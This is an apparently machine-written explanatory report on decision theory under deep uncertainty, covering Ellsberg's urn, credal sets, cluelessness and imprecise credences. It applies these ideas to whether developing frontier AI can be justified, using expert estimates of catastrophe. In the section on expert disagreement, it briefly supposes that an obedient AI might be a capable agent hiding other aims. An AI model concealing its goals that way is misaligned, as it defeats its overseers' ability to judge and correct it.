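# Justifying the development of a technology when it is deeply uncertain whether it will do more good than harm

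## The decision, and how sets of probabilities describe it

Decision theory studies how people and organisations should choose when they do not know what will result from their choices. Its standard advice is to take the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. This requires a probability for each outcome, and the developer of a new technology may not have one that the evidence supports. There may be good reasons to expect large benefits and good reasons to fear a catastrophe, and the developer may be able to say only that the chance of catastrophe is between a few per cent and a few tens of per cent. If the expected value is positive at one end of that range and negative at the other, the developer cannot say whether the technology will do more good than harm, and must decide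 whether going ahead is still justified.

Whether proceeding is rational, given the developer's own aims and evidence, is a separate question from whether the developer can justify it to the people who would suffer the harm. Proceeding might be rational even if the developer can't justify it to them. Both questions arise for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because informed people disagree widely about how likely such systems are to lead to disaster.

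### Known risks, close calls and indeterminate signs

Suppose a technology would bring a net benefit of 10 units if it goes well and a net loss of 90 if it ends in catastrophe, measured against a baseline of zero for what would happen if the developer did not proceed. The break-even probability of catastrophe is then 10 per cent, because a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 exactly offsets a 10 per cent chance of losing 90.

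Suppose that a thousand comparable projects have finished and 50 of them ended in catastrophe. The developer then faces a known risk of 5 per cent, and the expected value of proceeding is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = +5.

Now suppose there is no track record, and the developer, after thinking hard, arrives at a credence of exactly 0.10 in catastrophe, where a credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The expected value of proceeding is zero. The decision is close but not vague, because proceeding is exactly as good as not proceeding.

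Another developer's evidence leaves open every probability from 0.02 to 0.30. Compared with not proceeding, the expected value of proceeding is +8 at 0.02 and −20 at 0.30. The sign of an option's expected value is indeterminate when, as here, it is positive on some of the probabilities that the evidence allows and negative on others, relative to a stated alternative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a test that distinguishes an indeterminate sign from a tie. Any small improvement to one side breaks a tie, but it may not settle an indeterminate sign. If the technology brings an extra half unit of benefit whatever happens, the developer with a credence of 0.10 now has an expected value of +0.5 and a reason to proceed. For the developer with the range, the expected values move from between −20 and +8 to between −19.5 and +8.5, so the sign is still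 indeterminate. Someone who mistakes an indeterminate sign for a tie will let a minor commercial advantage decide the matter when it is far too small to do so.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, either by calculation or from the statistics of past cases, and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot measure. Knight thought that people usually cannot measure uncertainty when the situation is too unusual to belong to any group of similar cases. A technology that nobody has built before fits this description well. Later writers use the terms Knightian uncertainty, deep uncertainty and ambiguity. This report uses all three for uncertainty in which the evidence does not support any single probability.

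Knight did not think the distinction between risk and uncertainty always mattered to behaviour. He held that a person facing a single isolated case estimates the odds and feels towards that estimate as they would towards any other probability. He also doubted that sensible people often treat a case as wholly isolated, except when their entire fortune or their life is at stake. This seems to imply that the distinction matters least for the largest one-off gambles, which is awkward for anyone who cites Knight as a reason to handle such gambles differently.

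### Ellsberg's urn

Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used imaginary bets to dispute Knight's view of behaviour. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The player will draw one ball at random. Ellsberg asks the player to choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV. The last column shows the expected winnings, given what the player knows.

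| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.33 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 | anywhere from $0 to $66.67 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | anywhere from $33.33 to $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III. In both cases they take the bet with the known odds. No assignment of probabilities can produce this pattern in someone who maximises expected value. Suppose such a person gives red, black and yellow the probabilities r, b and y. If they prefer I to II, r must be greater than b. If they also prefer IV to III, b + y must be greater than r + y, so b must be greater than r, which contradicts the first preference. The contradiction arises whatever the size of the prize.

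The contradiction mattered because of a theory the statistician L. J. Savage had published in 1954. Savage laid down axioms for rational preference and showed that anyone who obeys them acts as though they assigned a probability to every event. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires a person choosing between two options to ignore any outcome in which both pay the same. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with $100 added to each if the ball is yellow, so a player who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

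Players could have made a mistake, so Ellsberg invited people to reconsider their answers in light of the axioms. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms or said they would. But a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, stood by their original choices. Guarding against the worst outcome does not explain their choices, because all four bets have the same worst outcome, $0, and the same best outcome, $100.

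Ellsberg proposed that they are responding to the quality of their information about how likely the events are, rather than to the relative likelihood itself or the size of the prizes. He called this feature ambiguity and said it depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information. Ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of information, if the sources conflict or nobody knows how relevant they are. Ellsberg said the results of research and development, for example, were likely to be ambiguous, and he treated wide disagreement between people's expectations as one sign of ambiguity.

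Studies disagree about how common aversion to ambiguity is. Oechssler and Roomets's 2015 review of 40 urn experiments, cited in *What I Disbelieve* (2026), found it in slightly more than half of subjects. *What I Disbelieve* itself reports only 6.4 per cent when participants expressed how strongly they disbelieved each possibility. Outside the laboratory, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, offered almost 2,200 Dutch adults repeated choices between a bet on the stock market and a lottery with stated odds. The participants disliked ambiguity on average, but they fell into four groups, each with 20 to 30 per cent of the sample: those who behaved much as they would under known risk, those who avoided ambiguity, those who mildly sought it, and those whose choices were too erratic to classify. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026),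 in *Ever since Ellsberg*, found that individual choices fit the expected-value model (with utilities in place of money) as well under unknown probabilities as under known ones, though subjects varied a good deal.

Ambiguity aversion also depends on whether people face gains or losses, and on how likely these are. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, had more than 500 participants choose between bags of coloured chips with known and unknown contents, for gains or losses of up to €20. People avoided the unknown bag when they had a moderate chance of a gain. With losses, or with chances of about one in ten, they were neutral or even preferred the unknown bag. A developer weighing a smallish chance of a very large loss therefore faces different conditions from those in which Ellsberg's pattern is most reliable.

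It is also somewhat unclear why people avoid ambiguity when they do. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, argued that people avoid a vague bet when comparison with a clearer one, or with a better-informed person, reminds them how little they know. The effect seems to vanish when people judge the vague bet alone. Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2008), in *Causes of ambiguity aversion*, suspected a fear of looking foolish. In their experiment, nobody else could tell which outcome a participant was hoping for, and the aversion disappeared. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Ambiguity attitudes*, reviewed the experimental work and found the evidence on psychological mechanisms mixed.

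None of this settles how a developer ought to choose. If people avoid ambiguity mainly because they worry about being judged, then the popularity of bets I and IV is weak evidence that preferring them is wise. The urn example still shows that a person can know some odds and not others, and that someone who wants to respect this difference will make choices that no single probability assignment can represent.

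### Credal sets and lower and upper expected values

A set of probability functions can describe the player's position even if a single one cannot. (A probability function assigns every claim a number from 0 to 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the number for "one or the other is true" is the sum of their numbers.) In Ellsberg's own description of the urn, the player knows that red has probability 1/3, yellow has some probability λ between 0 and 2/3, and black has the remaining 2/3 − λ. Each value of λ gives one probability function. The player's information rules out all other functions but gives no reason to favour any value of λ over another, so the player is neither completely ignorant nor facing a known risk.

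A set of this kind, called a credal set or representor, contains all the probability functions that the evidence leaves open. It is often pictured as a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion consistent with the evidence. The person whose beliefs the set represents has a definite view only when all the members agree.

Someone who has watched a coin land heads on about half of a hundred tosses has a credal set in which the only probability of heads is 0.5. For an untested coin that might have any bias, the probabilities of heads in the set run from 0 to 1. Under a theory that requires a single probability, it has to be 0.5 for both coins. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that declining to give a single number could come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one, rather than from muddled thinking (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's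 *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). This view is disputed.

The definitions carry over to decisions without much trouble. Let f be an option, let f(ω) be its value if the world turns out to be in state ω, and let p be a probability function. The expected value of f on p is

Eₚ(f) = Σ p(ω) × f(ω), added up over all the states ω.

With a credal set P in place of a single p, each member of P yields its own expected value. The smallest and the largest of these are the option's lower and upper expected values:

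lower expected value of f = the minimum of Eₚ(f) over all p in P

upper expected value of f = the maximum of Eₚ(f) over all p in P

(If P does not contain its end points, the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound replace the minimum and the maximum.) For the bet on black, the minimum is $0 and the maximum is $66.67. For the bet on red, both are $33.33.

The two summary figures for an event don't show how its probability is related to the probabilities of other events. Black and yellow each have a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3, but the probability of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3, because every function in the set that makes black less likely makes yellow more likely by the same amount. A player who kept only the two ranges might wrongly suppose that "black or yellow" was even more uncertain than either color alone. Options therefore have to be compared on the same probability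 function before asking whether the comparison holds across the whole set.

Picking one reasonable number from a range of probabilities and carrying on as usual can make the decision arbitrary. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent. The bets on offer include one that pays 4 on tails, one that pays 4 on heads, and a mixed bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The tails bet has the highest expected value if the probability of heads is below 2/5, the heads bet if it is above 2/3, and the mixed bet if it is in between. The permitted range includes probabilities of all three kinds, so the choice of number determines the choice of bet, even though the evidence gives no reason to choose that number over others in the range.

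### The running example

The developer's problem has the same structure. Suppose that a technology will end in catastrophe with probability p, and that the evidence allows any p from 0.02 to 0.30. The developer can Proceed at full scale, Scale back by deploying the same technology at 60 per cent of full scale, Stage the technology through a limited release with safeguards, or Hold and not release it. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of the danger from AI or anything else.

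Proceeding brings +10 if things go well, which has probability 1 − p, and −90 in a catastrophe, which has probability p. Its expected value is therefore

10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p.

Scaling back multiplies both payoffs by 0.6, to +6 and −54, so its expected value is 6 × (1 − p) − 54 × p = 6 − 60p. Staging has payoffs of +4 and −20, so its expected value is 4 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 4 − 24p. Holding is worth 0 for every p. None of these expected values increases with p, so each option's upper expected value occurs at p = 0.02 and its lower expected value at p = 0.30.

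| Option | If it goes well | If catastrophe | Expected value | At p = 0.02 (upper) | At p = 0.30 (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +10 | −90 | 10 − 100p | +8 | −20 |
| Scale back | +6 | −54 | 6 − 60p | +4.8 | −12 |
| Stage | +4 | −20 | 4 − 24p | +3.52 | −3.2 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with Hold, all three ways of going ahead have an indeterminate sign. Proceed and Scale back both break even at p = 0.10, because Scale back shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. Stage gives up 60 per cent of the benefit of proceeding but removes nearly 78 per cent of the loss, so it breaks even at a higher p of 1/6, or about 0.17.

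The example makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats p as a fact about the technology that doesn't depend on which option the developer takes, which Troffaes calls act-state independence. The safeguards in Stage therefore make a catastrophe smaller but not less likely, though a real safeguard might do both. The example also puts a finite value on catastrophe and counts every unit of value equally, so a loss of 90 is exactly nine times as bad as a gain of 10 is good. Giving Hold a value of zero assumes that nothing happens if this developer abstains, and in particular that nobody else builds the same thing.

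The developer could find the best option directly from the formulas if it had a single p, but it cannot do so with a range. Mogensen (2019) makes the general point in *Maximal cluelessness* that maximising expected value presumes one probability function, so someone with a set of them (a credal set) needs another criterion.

Theorists have proposed several decision rules. A developer can use the expected-value rule, which selects the option with the highest expected value, if it first settles on one probability. Γ-maximin selects the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest. Maximality permits an option unless one other option has higher expected value on every probability in the set. E-admissibility, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability in the set.

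## Whether the probability of net benefit should be a number or a range

The running example took it for granted that the developer's evidence leaves open a range of probabilities. Many decision theorists would object at this point, because they think a rational person always has a single credence, however rough. The argument for a range in the case of frontier AI has three premises:

1. The evidence does not single out one probability that frontier AI will do more good than harm.
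2. A person's credence should be no more precise than their evidence.
3. The range that remains includes the break-even probability, so the sign of the expected value is indeterminate.

A developer who rejects either of the first two can go back to a single number. One who accepts both but rejects the third has a range that is entirely on one side of break-even, and so knows whether to expect net good or net harm.

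The running example has only two outcomes, so the probability of net benefit is 1 − p, which lies between 0.70 and 0.98. The developer can therefore be confident that the technology will probably do good. But proceeding breaks even at p = 0.10, so justifying it requires a probability of net benefit above 0.90. The answer to the common survey question "Will AI probably be good for us?" could therefore be yes on every probability in the credal set while the sign of the expected value remains indeterminate.

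### Current estimates

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts about AI every month. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports how the panel, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) answered the same questions about catastrophes in May and June 2026. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives a 2 per cent chance that by 2100 it will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The chance rises to 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

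The same experts gave both the 2 and 10 per cent figures under different assumptions, so the gap between them is not a disagreement. A developer would also need a probability for rapid progress to combine them into a single number. The medians do not show how much individual panellists' estimates differ.

Estimates of the benefits are harder to use. In April and May 2026 the panel considered AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 per cent of experts, 69.8 per cent of superforecasters and 42.0 per cent of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities of benefit. If every expert thought a positive effect had a 60 per cent chance, the share expecting one could be 100 per cent. An expert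 can also expect a positive effect on the United States while putting the chance of a global catastrophe at 10 per cent.

Other groups have answered questions about extinction or something close to it. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares their answers with those of an audience at Harvard, who answered nearly the same question before the event began. A version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) with figures from March 2026 gives forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus. An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply, with a concerned group made up entirely of experts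 in the field and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. The last column of the table puts each estimate into the running example as if it were p. The payoffs are invented and the estimates concern different events, so the column shows only how much the result depends on the choice of estimate.

| Who answered | Event | Estimate | Expected value of Proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% (median) | +8 |
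| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% (median) | 0 |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | about 3% (part of a mean) | +7 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% (median) | +5 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 16.2% (mean) | −6.2 |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same | 50.5% (mean) | −40.5 |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | −10 |
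| Sceptical forecasters | The same | 0.12% | +9.9 |

Experts have disagreed widely about the risks of AI for years. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts, who put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that in the 2023 survey, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to consequences as serious as extinction. Individual estimates differ even more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

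Some of this spread has little to do with the evidence about AI. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and its members picked from bands of probabilities instead of giving a figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. But differences in wording cannot explain the gap in the project with 22 participants. Both groups considered the same outcome by the same date, and the concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

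### Why the estimates stay far apart

Nobody has a track record to consult, and the available precedents suggest different outcomes. The expert panel rated how large AI's impact might be by 2040 on a scale of historical technologies. On average, they gave a 35 per cent chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24 per cent to agriculture, and 11 per cent to the rise of humans. Someone who takes electricity as the precedent will expect accidents and disruption but not mass death, while someone who takes the rise of humans may expect worse, because it went badly for many other species.

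Experts also disagree about what advanced AI would be. Field found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The same evidence can reassure the first camp and alarm the second, since an obedient system could be a tool working as expected or a capable agent hiding other aims. Field also found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. This suggests that some of the disagreement might disappear if everyone studied the same arguments. It is hard to know where the estimates would then settle, since people who study AI safety closely have often done so because they were already worried.

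People who agree about the technology can still disagree about how governments will respond to it. Some members of the expert panel thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less hopeful. An estimate for 2100 therefore depends on forecasts of both politics and engineering.

Forecasters know, moreover, that they have not thought of everything. A developer can list the main ways in which its technology might help or harm people, but it must leave a remainder for possibilities that have occurred to nobody. Suppose that across the futures on its list the probability of catastrophe is exactly 0.05, so that Proceed is worth +5. Suppose the developer gives a probability of 0.10 to the futures that are not on the list, and knows only that the value of proceeding there is somewhere between −90 and +10. The expected value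 of Proceed is then anywhere from

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−90) = −4.5 to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = +5.5.

With these payoffs, if the unlisted futures get more than about 5.3 per cent of the weight, we can't tell whether the expected net benefit is positive or negative, even with a precise probability for every listed future.

The developer has some reason to doubt that the unlisted futures resemble the listed ones, because people do not discover possibilities at random. They notice the ones that interest them, that their colleagues talk about, or that suit what they are already doing. When someone discovers a new danger, there may be many more to find, or people may just have been searching mainly for dangers. A company's product teams have probably explored the benefits more thoroughly than the harms, and its safety teams have probably done the opposite. Nobody knows the overall bias well enough to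 correct for it. But the figure of −4.5 is very pessimistic, because it is based on the assumption that every unlisted future is a catastrophe, and a developer that searches hard may find that the important considerations are few enough to examine one by one. Being unaware of some futures is a good reason to widen the range, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

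A developer who cannot tell whether the good or the bad consequences of a technology will be larger could treat the two outcomes as equally likely and ignore them. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, explains when this is reasonable. If a man helps an old lady across the road, he changes the timing of other people's days by a few seconds, which affects which children they conceive, and so on for centuries. Helping her might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator, but for every story in which it does, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. Greaves thinks he should give the two stories equal credence, so that the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on. She calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't think it should trouble anyone.

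The reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without restriction. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf and that each cover is a single colour. You could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a probability of 1/2, or you could list n colours and give red 1/n. Greaves concedes that nobody has stated exactly when the principle applies, but argues that it plainly does in cases like that of the old lady, where each story has a precise counterpart.

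Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable consequences will tend to be substantially better than the other's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetric, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to treat them as equally strong.

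Frontier AI seems to fit this description. Most of the expert panel (72.7 per cent) expect AI to make people better at solving problems, which could have good effects for a very long time. But the median expert thinks that, if AI progress is rapid, there is roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of the world's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The argument that AI will help scientists doesn't exactly mirror the argument that it will help autocrats, so a developer can't cancel one against the other, as the man in the road can with his two stories about the dictator.

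Greaves goes on to explore the idea that people in this position should have a credal set instead of a single credence. She does not insist on it. A sceptic, she notes, could say that each of us should simply settle on a credence by whatever means and then maximise expected value, and she allows that the sceptic may turn out to be right. Mogensen is less accommodating, and thinks that a precise probability distribution "seems to radically understate the depth of our uncertainty" in cases like the bed nets. (He combines this view with the maximality rule to argue that a donor need not prefer a malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children.)

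### Whether credence should match the evidence

Complex cluelessness shows that evidence can be hard to weigh, but not that someone who finds it hard to weigh should not have a precise credence. The best-known argument for that further claim comes from the philosopher James Joyce. Vallinder sets out Joyce's position in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* with three urns of a hundred marbles each. You know that half the marbles in the first urn are black and half are white. You know that all the marbles in the second are black or white, but you don't know the proportions. You know nothing about the colours in the third.

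In the first case, your credence that a marble drawn at random will be black should be 0.5. The principle of indifference also gives 0.5 for the black-and-white urn with unknown proportions. For the urn with unknown colours, it gives 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into "black" and "not black", and 1/11 if you divide them into the eleven basic colour words of English. Joyce thinks that finding the right way to divide them would not solve the real problem, because any precise credence about the two urns with unknown contents would mean acting as if you had evidence that you don't have. On Joyce's view, the honest response is to represent your beliefs with a set containing every credence function compatible with what you know.

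Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, gives a different argument, about how people ought to react to small pieces of evidence. A detective knows that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 accuse Smith, but Jones's footprints were at the scene. Smith has an alibi and a criminal past, Jones has neither, the gun was Smith's, and a lie detector with an accuracy of 71 per cent points to Jones. After weighing all this, the detective has no idea who did it, and then learns that 69 witnesses accused Smith, not 68. Schoenfield thinks the detective can reasonably remain just as baffled. A detective with precise credences could not, because being no more confident in either suspect would mean a credence of exactly 0.5 in each, and one more witness would have to make Smith the more likely culprit. The running example used the same test to distinguish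 a tie from an indeterminate sign, but with a small addition to the payoff instead of the evidence.

Schoenfield's conclusion helps Joyce less than it seems to. She holds that the evidence supports a precise credence, but that people with limited minds need not have one. Her example is the claim that on average 24 men in Bulgaria stand on their heads on Sundays. We know a fair amount about why people stand on their heads and about the population of Bulgaria, so she thinks the claim is hard to give a probability because the evidence is complicated, not because there is too little of it.

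Part of her reason for this compromise is a problem for anyone who uses credal sets. Suppose a fair coin decides which suspect goes into which of two cells, and the detective doesn't know how it landed. A new witness looks at the prisoners and says that the one in Cell 1 is guilty. Before the witness spoke, every function in the detective's credal set gave a probability of 0.5 that the prisoner in Cell 1 was guilty. Now every function gives a little more, so the detective should think that this prisoner is probably guilty. Tomorrow the detective will learn whether the prisoner is Smith or Jones, but one more witness against either suspect makes no difference to someone so baffled. The detective therefore knows today that, with better information tomorrow, they will have no idea whether the prisoner in Cell 1 is guilty. It seems odd not to adopt the better-informed opinion straight away. Elga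 raises a related objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, about bets that people with imprecise credences might turn down.

It matters to a developer whether Joyce or Schoenfield is right. On Joyce's view, the range should stay wide until new evidence comes in, regardless of who assesses the existing evidence. If Schoenfield is right, a wide range partly reflects the developer's own limits, so a company with more analysts and time might be expected to narrow it without running new tests.

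### Deep uncertainty as a fragile best guess

Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees with Greaves that complex cluelessness is a deeper problem than simple cluelessness, but thinks that a single number can still describe the uncertainty. A credence is fragile if the person expects it to change a lot with further investigation, and resilient if they don't. In simple cluelessness the credence is resilient, because no amount of study would reveal which small movements of the hand prevent hurricanes. In complex cluelessness it is fragile, and further study has a reasonable chance of improving it.

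A calculation shows how the same number can be resilient for one developer and fragile for another. One standard way to model a credence about a repeated event treats the person as if they had already seen α cases in which it happened and β in which it did not. Their credence that it will happen next time is α/(α + β), and if they then see it happen y times in n new cases, the credence becomes

(α + y)/(α + β + n).

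A developer who knows of 50 catastrophes in 1,000 comparable projects has a credence of 0.05 that the next will end in catastrophe. One more catastrophe raises this to 51/1,001, or about 0.051. Another developer also starts at 0.05, but from a guess given the weight of only 20 cases (α = 1, β = 19). One more catastrophe raises that credence to 2/21, or about 0.095, nearly the break-even probability in the running example. Before the new case, both developers expect +5 from proceeding, but the second has much more reason to keep investigating.

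Carr (2019) also defends precise credences. Carr argues that when it is indeterminate what the evidence supports, people should be uncertain about what to believe, but their credences can still be precise.

Lewis's main objection to credal sets is that a single member can prevent a verdict. If one probability function in the set favours holding back and all the others favour proceeding, the set as a whole favours neither, which he calls "radically anti-majoritarian". This would make sense if we had no idea which members were more plausible than others, but he thinks we nearly always have some idea, and a set without weights leaves that information out. For example, he might think that the chance of rain tomorrow could be 0.05 and could be 0.7, and still find one figure more reasonable than the other.

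Lewis also appeals to his forecasting results. In December 2017 he estimated the chance that another member of the European Union would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. There were 27 countries to consider and a year of politics ahead, and he answered 10 per cent with almost no research. No country scheduled one. His Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so that lower is better, was 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Someone who always answers 50 per cent would score 0.5. Lewis's score across all his questions was about 0.23, and the median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32. Quick guesses on murky questions therefore do considerably better than chance. A person whose range for the referendum included probabilities above 0.5 could not have said whether an even bet against it was worth taking.

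These results don't show that the person with the range has made a mistake. A range is not a random number, and someone who has one may still name 10 per cent when a forecasting site requires a figure. Naming it when required doesn't show that they believe it, or that it should decide a much larger question when they don't have to rely on it. A developer in doubt about the total consequences can look to other considerations, such as its promises or the objections of the people at risk, instead of relying on a weak hunch. Lewis would reply that even a weak hunch should decide the matter if there is nothing else to go on. That seems right if the hunch is at least slightly better than chance. But systematic bias can make a hunch worse than chance, and developers have commercial reasons for optimism.

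The main doubt is how far success at forecasting carries over to the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Lewis argues that political forecasters also have to go well beyond the available base rates, for example when they judge whether press rumours mean that an official will soon lose his job. But those questions resolve within months, so forecasters can learn from their errors, and they can't do that with a catastrophe by 2100. Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would teach us little, because that outcome is only about 1.25 times as likely on the sceptics' figure of 0.12 per cent as on the concerned experts' figure of 20 per cent (0.9988 divided by 0.80). The forecasting record is good evidence against very wide ranges on ordinary questions, but it gives much less reason to trust a probability of AI catastrophe to the nearest few percentage points, which is roughly the accuracy that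 a developer near break-even would need.

### What fixes the ends of the range

Whether a range crosses break-even depends on values as well as probabilities. If success brings a gain of G and catastrophe a loss of L, the break-even probability of catastrophe is G/(G + L), which is 10 per cent in the running example. If the loss were 990, break-even would be 1 per cent, and proceeding would be clearly bad across a range of 2 to 30 per cent. If the loss were only 20, break-even would be one third, and proceeding would be clearly good across the same range. People can therefore agree on the range and still disagree about whether the sign of the expected value is indeterminate.

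The ends of the range need a justification too. Roger White, a critic of imprecise credences, thought their defenders were committed to a rule he called the Chance Grounding Thesis. It allows a precise credence only when you know the objective chances, and says that otherwise your credence should spread over every chance your evidence leaves open.

Joyce showed that this can't be quite right. In his example, an urn contains coins with unknown biases, but you know that for each coin with a chance α of landing heads there is another with a chance of 1 − α. Someone takes a coin at random and tosses it. As far as you know, it could have any bias, so according to the thesis you should spread your credence over the whole range from 0 to 1. But the biases are symmetrical around one half, so every credence function compatible with your evidence gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5. Your credence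 should therefore be precise, even though you know nothing about this particular coin's bias.

Vallinder repairs the thesis by letting evidence limit how you spread your credence over the possible chances, as well as which chances are possible. But the repaired rule has a much worse problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose your credence that an untested coin will land heads runs from 0 to 1, and you toss it a thousand times and get 500 heads. Most people would conclude that the coin is close to fair. But your credal set contains some members that the tosses barely change. One of them, with α = 900,000 and β = 100,000, starts at 0.9 and moves only to 900,500/1,001,000, or about 0.8996. For any probability between 0 and 1, some member of the set ends up there after the tosses, so the range never narrows. Joyce suggested, without endorsing it, that one could leave out functions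 with extreme starting points. Vallinder proves that this doesn't work, because whatever range you start with will remain after any number of tosses.

Joyce accepts that someone in total ignorance cannot learn. Vallinder argues that the problem is much more widespread. Someone who includes every credence function compatible with their evidence must start, before any evidence arrives, with a credence of 0 to 1 in almost everything, and many of these ranges will never narrow. If this is right, a strict reading of the claim that credence should be no more precise than the evidence has implausibly broad consequences. It would make it indeterminate whether to expect more good than harm from developing frontier AI, and it could do the same for an ordinary product such as a new kind of kettle.

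The obvious remedy is to leave out members that change too little in response to evidence. In the model above, suppose that α + β, the number of imaginary past cases, is fixed at s, while α can be anything from 0 to s. After y occurrences in n cases, the range runs from y/(n + s) to (y + s)/(n + s). If s = 2, the range after 500 heads in a thousand tosses is about 0.499 to 0.501, so learning is possible again.

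But someone has to choose s. A developer might regard ten earlier generations of its technology, none of which caused a catastrophe, as comparable to the next one. With s = 1, the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0 to 1/11 (about 0.09), and proceeding has positive expected value across the whole range. With s = 2, it ranges from 0 to 2/12 (about 0.17), and the expected value is positive at some probabilities in the range and negative at others. The ten cases give no reason to prefer either value of s. A critic might add that the next generation is not comparable to the last ten, which would leave the developer with no relevant cases. Vallinder concludes that the choice of starting set has to be largely subjective. This removes much of the advantage that defenders of ranges claimed over people who choose a single number subjectively.

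A range with somewhat arbitrary ends can still be less arbitrary than a point chosen from within it, just as "between 40 and 60 people came" may be a better report than "53 people came" from someone who didn't count. Mogensen mentions that the credal set could have blurred edges, with probability functions belonging to it to different degrees. Lewis observes that one could then average the functions, using these degrees as weights, which would bring back the single number.

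Critics of imprecise credences also find it suspicious that the ranges in these debates are centered on 0.5. Someone unsure whether a project speeds up or slows down AI development might report a credence of 0.4 to 0.6 that it speeds it up. If they weigh every point in that range equally, the average is exactly 0.5, which favors neither view. Any other range of the same width would favor one of them. If their actual range were 0.45 to 0.65, for example, the average would be 0.55, and they would think the project more likely to speed up development than to slow it down.

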